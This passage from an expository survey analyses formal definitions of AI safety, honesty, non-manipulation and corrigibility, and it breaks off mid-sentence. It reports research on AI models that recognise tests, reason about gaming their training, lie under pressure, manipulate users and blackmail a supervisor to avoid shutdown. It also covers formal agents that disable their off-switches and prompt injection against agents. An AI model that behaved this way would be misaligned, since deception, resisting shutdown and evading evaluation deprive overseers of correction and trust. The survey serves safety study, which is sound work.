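The fairness and copyright definitions borrow the form of differential privacy, but most work on AI safety does not. Some researchers define a system as safe if an attacker can rarely win a game against it, as cryptographers do for encryption. Others hope to prove that a system does little harm in a mathematical model of the world. AI companies mostly test how their models behave and argue from the results that the risk is low.

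### Safety as a game

In cryptography, a security game is a contest with an attacker under exact rules. For encryption, the attacker might choose two messages, receive one encrypted and guess which it was. A random guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the success rate minus one half. The scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage. Cryptographers usually prove this by showing that an attacker with a larger advantage could be used to solve a well-studied problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

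*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines such games for AI agents, which are language models that act through other software. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize unread emails. The agent then writes a short program that fetches the emails and passes them back to the model. One email may contain an attacker's instructions, which the agent should summarize without obeying.

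The definitions use a condition φ(prompt, context, result), which is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. The context here is the text of the emails. In the completeness game, an algorithm that has not seen the trained model chooses a prompt and a context, and the system responds. The system is p-complete if φ is true with probability at least p for every such efficient algorithm. This is already demanding, since the algorithm can copy a published jailbreak.

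Depending on the version of the security game, the attacker may also inspect the model, alter its training data or query it beforehand. The attacker then chooses a final prompt and wins if φ is false. Trivial wins don't count, such as teaching the model that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus the failure rate that completeness already allows, which is 1 − p. If p is 99% and no attacker has an advantage above 2%, attacks succeed at most 3% of the time. But if p is 80%, attacks can succeed 20% of the time even when no attacker has a positive advantage (ε = 0).

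Like differential privacy, this definition covers a whole procedure, applies to every efficient attacker with the listed abilities and has a graded parameter. However, the game scores only one answer. An attacker who succeeds 3% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The main difficulty is φ, which Villa and colleagues describe as "not implementable". A privacy auditor can count correct guesses, but nobody can write a program that decides who won this game, so its auditor needs people to judge the results. Those people may disagree, and the developer may choose a φ that others would reject.

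### A generator and a filter

Villa and colleagues prove a composition theorem for systems in which one model, the generator, proposes an answer and another, the filter, checks it. The generator might be responsible for helpfulness and the filter for harmlessness. Their failure probabilities add, so if the generator is 98% complete for its task and the filter is 99% complete for its own, the combination is at least 97% complete. The attacker's chances of winning add in the same way.

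The proof sketch omits the case where the generator gives a helpful but dangerous answer to an innocent question and the filter correctly blocks it. Neither part has failed at its own task, but the user gets an empty answer. The bound holds only if φ accepts that empty answer. But if φ accepted empty answers to every question, a system that never answered anything would be perfectly complete and secure.

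The theorem also assumes that both parts are secure. Villa and colleagues suggest that the filter may have to be about as complex as the generator. They don't prove that any existing agent is secure, and there is no well-studied hard problem on which to base such a proof.

### A claimed conflict with privacy

The same paper claims that protecting the confidentiality of training data, as researchers usually define it, is incompatible with usefulness. Its example is a classifier that learns from n labelled pictures of cats and dogs. An attacker who knows all but one training example tries to tell which of two candidates completed the set, and guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + a. The argument then goes as follows:

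1. The classifier trained on correct labels is right with probability p.
2. Swap the labels "cat" and "dog" on one training picture at a time. Each swap changes the probability of any answer by at most 2a.
3. After n swaps, every label is reversed. A training algorithm that works equally well with either naming now gives the original answer with probability only 1 − p.
4. Therefore p − (1 − p) ≤ 2na, so p ≤ 1/2 + na.

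If a is negligible, as cryptographers normally require, the classifier is barely better than a coin flip. But differential privacy doesn't guarantee that a is negligible. At ε = 1 the attacker can be right 73.1% of the time, so a is 0.231, and with three or more pictures the bound on p exceeds 100% and no longer limits accuracy. With 60,000 pictures, the bound limits accuracy only if a is below 1/120,000. The theorem is a good argument for a graded parameter but not for giving up on private training, since the logistic regression that Shamsabadi and colleagues certified at ε = 0.55 was 91% accurate.

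### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. It would have three components:

- The **specification** describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
- The **world model** describes how the system's actions affect the world.
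- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For example, suppose an AI system switches the heater in a hospital incubator on or off once a minute. Under the specification, the temperature must never exceed 38 °C. In the world model, a minute of heating raises the temperature by 0.1 to 0.3 degrees, and a minute without heating lowers it by up to 0.1 degrees. The verifier confirms that the system turns the heater on only below 37.5 °C. If the temperature starts below 37.8 °C, it will therefore stay below 37.8 °C, whatever the exact changes within those ranges.

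The proof fails if a nurse moves the incubator into direct sunlight, because the temperature can then rise with the heater off. It also fails if someone adds a second heater, even one with its own proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where exact prediction is impossible, the model should allow for more possibilities than will actually occur.

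Many specifications are much harder to write than a temperature limit. A rule against harming people needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize in general and suggest using several specifications or definitions suited to a particular setting.

### Can anyone validate the world model?

Critics accept that such proofs can work in closed, well-understood settings, but doubt that they can cover systems that talk to people. The world model would have to describe how readers react to any message, including one written to exploit their psychology. A model that allowed every possible reaction would be correct but useless, because the verifier could never approve a message. A narrower model might leave out the reaction that leads to harm, and no experiment could show that nothing important was missing.

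In their published reply, supporters say that a world model needs to be sound but not necessarily exact. It can leave many details open, as the incubator model does. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if they differ. Supporters add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down for others to inspect.

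They also propose avoiding the need to model the user's psychology by letting the system return a solution only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system can then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. This works well for problems with a single checkable solution, but most advice, conversation and software have many acceptable versions. Monitoring doesn't solve this either, because a gradual change in someone's beliefs may do harm before it triggers an alarm.

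Differential privacy needs no model of the world outside the algorithm, because its proof concerns only the algorithm's own noise. It also doesn't guarantee that nobody will come to harm, as the case of the smoker and his insurer showed. A guarantee about harm has to describe what happens after the output leaves the computer, so, like a prior-dependent definition of privacy, it is only as reliable as its assumptions about the world.

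### How companies argue that their models are safe

Companies can test models that nobody knows how to verify, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide a rigorous guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Even if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about three per million miles. That limit holds only while conditions stay the same, and they could change if other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

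Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely to pervade their behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. The argument combines many kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training and tests of the current models. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company now rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

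In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is that the risk was indeed low. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, a reason that weakens as models improve, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training.

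Jurkovic and colleagues call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

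Outsiders may not be able to check such a judgement. In a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A privacy auditor, by contrast, can publish the number of models trained and the number flagged, so anyone can recalculate the bound.

The claims themselves are also less exact. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There is no agreed number that plays the part of ε, so a worrying result may lead to an argument about what "low" means. The three approaches compare with the seven features as follows:

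| Feature | Security games | Guaranteed Safe AI | Behavioural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim describes | Training and use together | A system in a world model | Particular trained models |
| Baseline | Failure rate that completeness allows | Usually none; a limit on harm | No standard one |
| Worst case | Every efficient attacker with the listed abilities | Everything the world model allows | No; only a sample of cases |
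| Graded parameter | ε, together with p | Bound on the probability of harm | Test scores, and words such as "low" |
| Composition | Failures of generator and filter add up, if φ handles empty answers | Needs a world model that covers all the parts | No general rule |
| Post-processing | No; someone can edit a harmless answer into a harmful one | Only for uses in the world model | No |
| Outside audit | Needs people to judge φ | Can check the proof, but not fully the world model | Can find failures, but not rule them out |

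### Tests that a model can recognize

A privacy audit can usually assume that the program behaves the same way under test as in normal use, because a random number generator has no information about who will examine the output.

A language model's behaviour depends on its input, which may contain clues that the model is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real cases, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2%. If it recognized every test, they would measure zero, and running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the misbehaviour.

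Models recognize some tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus, an older Anthropic model, scored nearly 80% on one measure of this ability, the highest of any model tested. A high score doesn't show that a model behaves worse outside tests, but it makes good test results harder to interpret. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

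A model may also reason about its own training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models. For example, it reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely later. The researchers noticed this at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, while reading transcripts of ordinary tests that did not mention training. They had not tried to elicit it.

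In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. Another model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers would want to remove, by behaving well only while training could change it. Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and may start to reason about how to earn them.

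Private gradient descent's guarantee holds however the model behaves. It covers every sequence of weights that training could produce, so nothing the model computes can raise the proved ε.

Højmark and Newman urge developers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, and to disclose any they find. Like a privacy audit, this search can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none.

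## Defining honesty and non-manipulation

Many people rely on language models for advice, so a guarantee that a model won't lie to or manipulate them would be valuable. Honesty here concerns what a system says, not what people report to it. Researchers have defined deception formally and measured honesty and manipulation in experiments. Several experiments compare two situations that differ in one respect, as differential privacy does.

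### Deception in a causal game

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception for causal games, which are diagrams of how the players' decisions affect each other and their rewards. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use this definition to test two ways of preventing deception. A player S deceives a player T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
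2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition relies on beliefs and intentions that can be inferred from behaviour, so it can apply to a program. A player believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. A player intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy, meaning that it would be willing to choose a different policy if the outcome were certain anyway.

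In their example, S is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

A weak S does best to bluff by defending. T then holds back and S gets 2 points, whereas if S retreats, T attacks and S gets 1. T has a false belief, because it acts as though S were strong and would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. S intends T's decision not to attack, because if T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points. Finally, S doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. By the same test, it doesn't believe that it is weak either, so the third condition also covers speakers who have no belief about whether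 what they say is true.

The bluff doesn't change T's estimate. S always defends, so T learns nothing from seeing it defend and still thinks there is a 90% chance that S is strong. T is worse informed only than it would be if S were honest, because an honest S would have revealed its weakness by retreating. Whether S has influenced T's beliefs therefore depends on the baseline.

Sahbane and colleagues first tried to prevent deception by removing any effect of S's action on T's decision during training. S then had no reason to bluff and learned to be honest. But this failed in a second game, where T had to guess a number that only S could see. S usually gained if T guessed correctly, but 10% of the time it could gain more by misleading T. With no influence on T during training, S couldn't learn to help T guess correctly either.

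The other method, shielding, checks a new policy for deception in every possible situation before S may adopt it. With this method, S learned the best honest policy in both games. However, shielding needs a safe policy to start from. The second game also has only six situations to check, while nobody could list every situation a chatbot might face.

### Honesty and accuracy

A speaker who sincerely repeats a common mistake is honest but inaccurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true.

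"The MASK Benchmark" uses 1,500 test cases, each about a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model is asked about the fact three times in neutral terms, and a consistent answer is treated as its belief. A separate prompt pressures the model to say something false, for example in a press statement. Comparing the neutral answer with the facts measures accuracy, and comparing it with the answer under pressure measures honesty.

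None of the 30 models tested in early 2025 was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also lied more often. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

Some later models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports an honesty rate of 95.4% on MASK. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for the model it assesses. A model can still score well on accuracy and badly on honesty. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a separate evaluation for Dutch government use, GPT-5 had the best factuality score, 0.76, and the worst honesty score, 0.14.

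The main MASK score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evades every question would score 100%. A model that tells the same lie in neutral and pressured settings would also pass, because the test would record the lie as the model's belief.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) conclude in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They tested four detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide beliefs. The detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

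### A condition on the listener's opinion

A privacy-style condition can avoid the problem of measuring beliefs. The following one is an illustration, not an established definition of honesty. Two prompts are neighbouring if they differ only in one opinion that the listener states. For example, both might ask whether antibiotics cure colds, but one adds "I think they do" and the other "I think they don't". Let M(p) be the claim in the system's reply to prompt p, such as "yes", "no" or "unsure". The condition requires, for all neighbouring prompts p and p′ and every set S of claims,

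Pr[M(p) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(p′) ∈ S] + δ

This condition rules out a common form of flattery, in which a model agrees with whatever the listener believes. The system can still adapt its tone, because the condition covers only the claim. *Position*, a 2026 paper on self-consistency, similarly treats flattery as a failure of consistency, in which a model's answers change with the user's preference.

Unlike differential privacy, this condition doesn't require noise, because a system can ignore the listener's opinions and still be useful. It could reach ε = 0 by deleting those opinions from the prompt before the model reads it, if it could recognize all of them.

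An auditor can test the condition by asking each version of a question many times. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies state that antibiotics cure colds when the person asking believes it, and 30 of 1,000 do when the person doesn't. These are the same counts as in the earlier audit with a planted record, so ε is at least 1.85 with 95% confidence. This audit takes far less computation because it needs 2,000 replies instead of 2,000 training runs. It still gives only a lower bound on ε, and the model may behave differently if it detects the test.

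As with group privacy, the bound weakens as more details change. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing five opinions can change the probability of a claim by a factor of up to 1.65, and changing twenty by a factor of up to 7.39. Someone's job, age and past questions may also reveal their opinion on a subject, so a model could flatter them even if they never state it. To cover such cases, the designer would have to treat all these details as a group or model how they relate to opinions, much as Pufferfish uses priors.

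### The consistent liar

Suppose a company's chatbot tells everyone that its drug has no side effects, although the company's own data show that it does. The chatbot says this whatever the listener's opinion, so it satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0. The condition is therefore not sufficient for honesty.

A smaller ε would not help, because the condition only limits what an answer may depend on, while an honest answer must depend on what the speaker believes. One could also require that a change in the system's belief usually changes its claim. But this requirement would not survive post-processing, since an editor could rewrite all the honest answers into the same claim. Auditing it would also require a reliable way to change or measure the system's beliefs.

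The condition isn't always necessary for honesty either. If a doctor who has examined a patient writes "I think it's pneumonia", that opinion is evidence, and a good adviser should take it into account.

### Training models to resist hints

Several research groups train models for this kind of consistency. Irpan, Turner and colleagues compare two methods in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Both start with a plain question and a version with a hint, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" One method records the model's answer to the plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the hint is present. The other trains the model to have matching internal activity on the two versions.

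To test the second idea, they copied the internal activity from the plain question into the model while it processed the version with the hint. In a small model, Gemma 2 2B, this raised the share of questions on which the model did not follow a wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Both training methods reduced flattery in models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on plain questions.

The baseline is the model's own answer without the hint. Irpan and colleagues note that such training makes existing good behaviour more robust but doesn't teach new good behaviour. If the original answer is a lie or a mistake, the model learns to repeat it consistently.

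Such training can also teach a model to ignore good advice. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models with four methods and tested them on questions the models got wrong without a hint. Before training, the models followed both correct and incorrect hints on more than half of these questions. Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of incorrect ones, with a difference of −2 to +7 percentage points across the four methods.

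The training rewards a model for ignoring every hint, since doing so can minimize its training error. Four in five hints in the training data were wrong. Earlier evaluations used only wrong hints, so they missed the harm of ignoring correct ones.

The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. During training, it always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal activity reduced the model's tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. A privacy-style guarantee would have to hold wherever the hint appeared, so results for one position can't establish it. According to *Position*, consistency training has even increased flattery in some experimental models.

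### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may be honest only because it expects a reward for honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this with pairs of models that have different beliefs about their grader, the program that scores answers during training. The work was a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI.

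1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another set of documents reversed these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted, but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
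3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.5 |
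| Late | 87% | 9% | 2.3 |

The last column applies the formula from privacy audits to these rates, without allowing for chance. Højmark and colleagues generally use a different measure, the gap in log-odds:

gap = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

where p and q are the rates for the two copies. By this formula the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. If the two copies satisfied a privacy-style bound with δ = 0, the gap could be at most 2ε, because the bound applies both to breaking the promise and to keeping it.

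The copies had to receive opposite beliefs about the grader and the leadership because, when the researchers changed only one party's preferences in earlier trials, the model sometimes inferred that the others wanted the same. A change in behaviour could then come from an attempt to please any of them. Comparing a copy with the original model could also mislead. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below the original model's, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

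The researchers used training because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognize it as a test. Training makes the pairs less exact than neighbouring datasets, since the two copies learned from different documents and may differ in other ways. The consistent liar is a counterexample here too, because a model that broke its promise 87% of the time under both beliefs would have a gap of zero.

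### What counts as manipulation

An honest speaker can still manipulate. In an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent plane crashes. Every statement is true. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and find that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements:

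| Element | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the system's reward in training | A system may not act on an incentive, or may manipulate without one |
| Intent | The system behaves as though it were planning to achieve something through the influence | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this, but without it accidents would count |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence them | It is unclear whether they must know how it works, how its developer trained it or only that it is running |
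| Harm | The influence leaves the person worse off | People disagree about which changes in beliefs and preferences are harmful |

Carroll and colleagues object to treating all intentional influence as manipulation, although doing so would avoid the need to judge harm. Their objection is that this definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn. Such a program has to change what students believe to be useful, and students can consent to the change. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence that a person knows about and accepts is persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them.

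### An experiment with 10,101 people

Google DeepMind measured manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on how to divide money between two invented funds.
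2. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side.
3. For half of the chat group, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
4. Participants rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

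An AI judge checked the policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% otherwise. Yet on policy the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants, and both were generally more effective than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, and attacks on other groups with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference.

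The choice of baseline may have affected the results. In finance, people changed their beliefs much more after chatting than after reading the cards. In health, the chats without manipulative instructions were worse than the cards at strengthening existing beliefs. But the health cards claimed to summarize reviews from focus groups, which may have made them unusually convincing. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

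Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) got a different result with simulated people. In *CogManip*, they ran 13 models through 1,000 conversations each and scored them for 15 manipulative strategies. The simulated users resisted less when the models manipulated more, with a correlation of −0.89. The human study is better evidence about people, because GPT-4o played the users in *CogManip* and a version of the same model judged the conversations, so the correlation may partly reflect how GPT-4o simulates and judges manipulation.

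### Limiting the change in beliefs

A privacy-style definition of non-manipulation could limit how much a system changes what people believe. As another illustration, take any event E that concerns what a person later believes or does, such as "she thinks the drug is safe". The definition requires

Pr[E after talking to the system] ≤ e^ε · Pr[E under the baseline] + δ

and the same with the two sides exchanged, for every person and every event. Suppose the baseline is no contact with the system. A salesman who raises the share of customers who believe a false claim from 20% to 40% then has an estimated ε of 0.7. A doctor who tells a patient that a scan has found a tumour might raise the probability that she believes she has one from 1% to nearly 100%, which gives an ε of about 4.6. The definition would allow the salesman more readily than the doctor.

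Non-manipulation is also harder to audit than differential privacy, because an auditor can rerun a program but can't return a person to an earlier state. An experiment can only compare groups, and an average may not reveal harm to a few people. If a chatbot converted one person in 100 to a conspiracy theory that 20% already believed, the share of believers would rise to 21% and the estimated ε would be only 0.05, even though the converted person's probability of believing the theory might have risen from almost zero to one.

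### Choosing the baseline

Under the **no contact** baseline, teaching is suspect. The designer also has to predict how people's beliefs would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues point out that initial beliefs are a poor substitute for this prediction, because people change anyway. For a service that recommends videos, "without the system" could mean that people see random videos, use a competitor's service or watch nothing. Some of them might have become more extreme in any case. In the game between S and T, this baseline would miss the bluff, because T's estimate is 90% with or without it.

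**Approval on reflection** allows any change that the person would endorse after thinking it over. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. This would permit maths lessons. But successful manipulation can change what people approve of, as when a recruit to a cult is glad to have joined. Asking in advance avoids this problem, but people can't always judge an idea before they have heard it. The designer therefore has to assume that some part of a person's judgement is stable and independent of the system, and decide when to consult it.

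**An honest adviser** who takes the system's place in the conversation is a more promising baseline. The doctor would pass, because an honest adviser would also report the tumour. The salesman and the consistent liar would fail if an honest adviser would rarely leave people with the same false belief. In the game, an honest S would reveal its weakness, so a bluffing S would fail too.

The designer can compare the system's replies with the adviser's without a model of how people react to them, which comparing the resulting beliefs would require. Suppose that, at every point in a conversation, the probability of each possible reply from the system is within a factor e^ε of its probability from the adviser. The listener's conclusions are post-processing and each next question is an adaptive choice, so after m replies the probability that the listener holds any particular belief is within a factor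 e^(mε) of what it would be with the adviser. This bound holds for every listener, however suggestible. If the adviser would leave one listener in 1,000 with a false belief, ten replies from the system at ε = 0.1 would leave at most about 2.7 in 1,000 with it on average.

| Baseline | What the designer must assume about people |
|---|---|
| No contact | How their beliefs would have changed anyway |
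| Approval on reflection | Which of their judgements count, and that the system hasn't shaped them |
| Honest adviser, comparing beliefs | How they react to the system and to the adviser |
| Honest adviser, comparing replies | Nothing about how they react |

However, comparing replies is very strict. Two honest advisers with different writing styles would have a huge ε relative to each other, because each would use sentences that the other almost never would. Comparing only the claims in the replies would solve this, but would ignore emphasis and emotional tone, which can also manipulate people.

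The designer would also have to build the adviser or specify exactly what it would say. One option is to use the same model without the hidden goal, but this would miss any dishonesty that the two versions share. The adviser also has to choose which facts to mention, since the warning about plane crashes contains only true statements. On a divisive political question, the two sides may not agree on which adviser is honest, and each would then calculate a different ε for the same system.

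## Defining corrigibility

Even an honest system may have the wrong goal, and its developers then need to be able to stop and change it. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not provoke them.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can achieve little once it is off. They looked for a utility function, the score an agent tries to maximize, that meets five conditions:

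1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They did not find one. A fixed reward for shutting down breaks the second or third condition. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If the reward is too high, the agent may do harm on purpose so that someone presses the button.

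### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard ready to blow up an AI system that turns against people, and proposed making the system indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues analyse a version with two scores. U_N measures success at the normal goal, and U_S rewards a safe shutdown. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If someone does, it receives U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

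f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

This correction makes the expected total the same with or without a press, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

But the correction also compensates the agent for breaking the button. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and can include a stop command at a small cost to its normal goal:

| | With a stop command | Without one |
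|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if someone does | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f(a) | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves the command out no matter how likely someone is to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any U_N to keep shutdown working. Before the button signal, it acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press the button.

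The agent may also arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the formula gives 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a reason to keep its off switch. A robot wants to benefit a human but isn't sure its plan would help. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

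Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot is 60% sure the plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 6 if the human always recognizes a bad plan and blocks it.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
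| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot grows more confident. With the human who sometimes errs, the advantage disappears at 95% confidence, and above that the robot does better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the plan's value has a reason to defer only if the human is fully rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot defers only if it is uncertain.

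A robot can be right to ignore a human, such as a toddler it is driving to preschool. But ignoring people is dangerous if the robot's confidence is mistaken. Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, though this makes it less useful. An agent that is uncertain only about details may still resist correction. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

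### Limiting the effect of a coming shutdown

A privacy-style condition could limit resistance without specifying the agent's goals. Like the condition for honesty, this one is only an illustration. Two situations are neighbouring if they differ only in whether a shutdown is coming and in what the agent can learn about it. For example, an email might say that the operators will switch off the agent at 5 pm, or that they will switch off an unrelated program. Let M(w) be everything the agent does in situation w before the time when the signal is due. For all neighbouring w and w′ and every set S of behaviours,

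Pr[M(w) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(w′) ∈ S] + δ

This would limit behaviour like the blackmail recounted in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). In that experiment, Claude 4, an older Anthropic model, could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. If a model made such a threat in 200 of 1,000 runs where the emails revealed the planned shutdown, and in 10 of 1,000 runs where they didn't, the estimated ε would be ln 20, or about 3.

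The condition also composes. If ten agents each satisfy it with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the group satisfies it with ε = 1, even if the agents respond to one another's actions.

However, it forbids some sensible behaviour. An agent that expects to stop at 5 pm should save its work and not start lifting a steel beam at 4:59. The designer would have to exempt such preparations, and a resourceful agent might disguise resistance as preparation.

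### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, restricts the agent's preferences instead of its behavior. The agent may prefer one trajectory (a possible history of the agent up to its shutdown) to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, encourage this pattern of preferences by penalizing agents for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which teaches them to choose between lengths at random.

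Under some further assumptions about competent choice, Thornley proves that such an agent is "neutral", which means that it never pays a cost just to make one length more likely than another. The example is an agent that cares only about paperclips:

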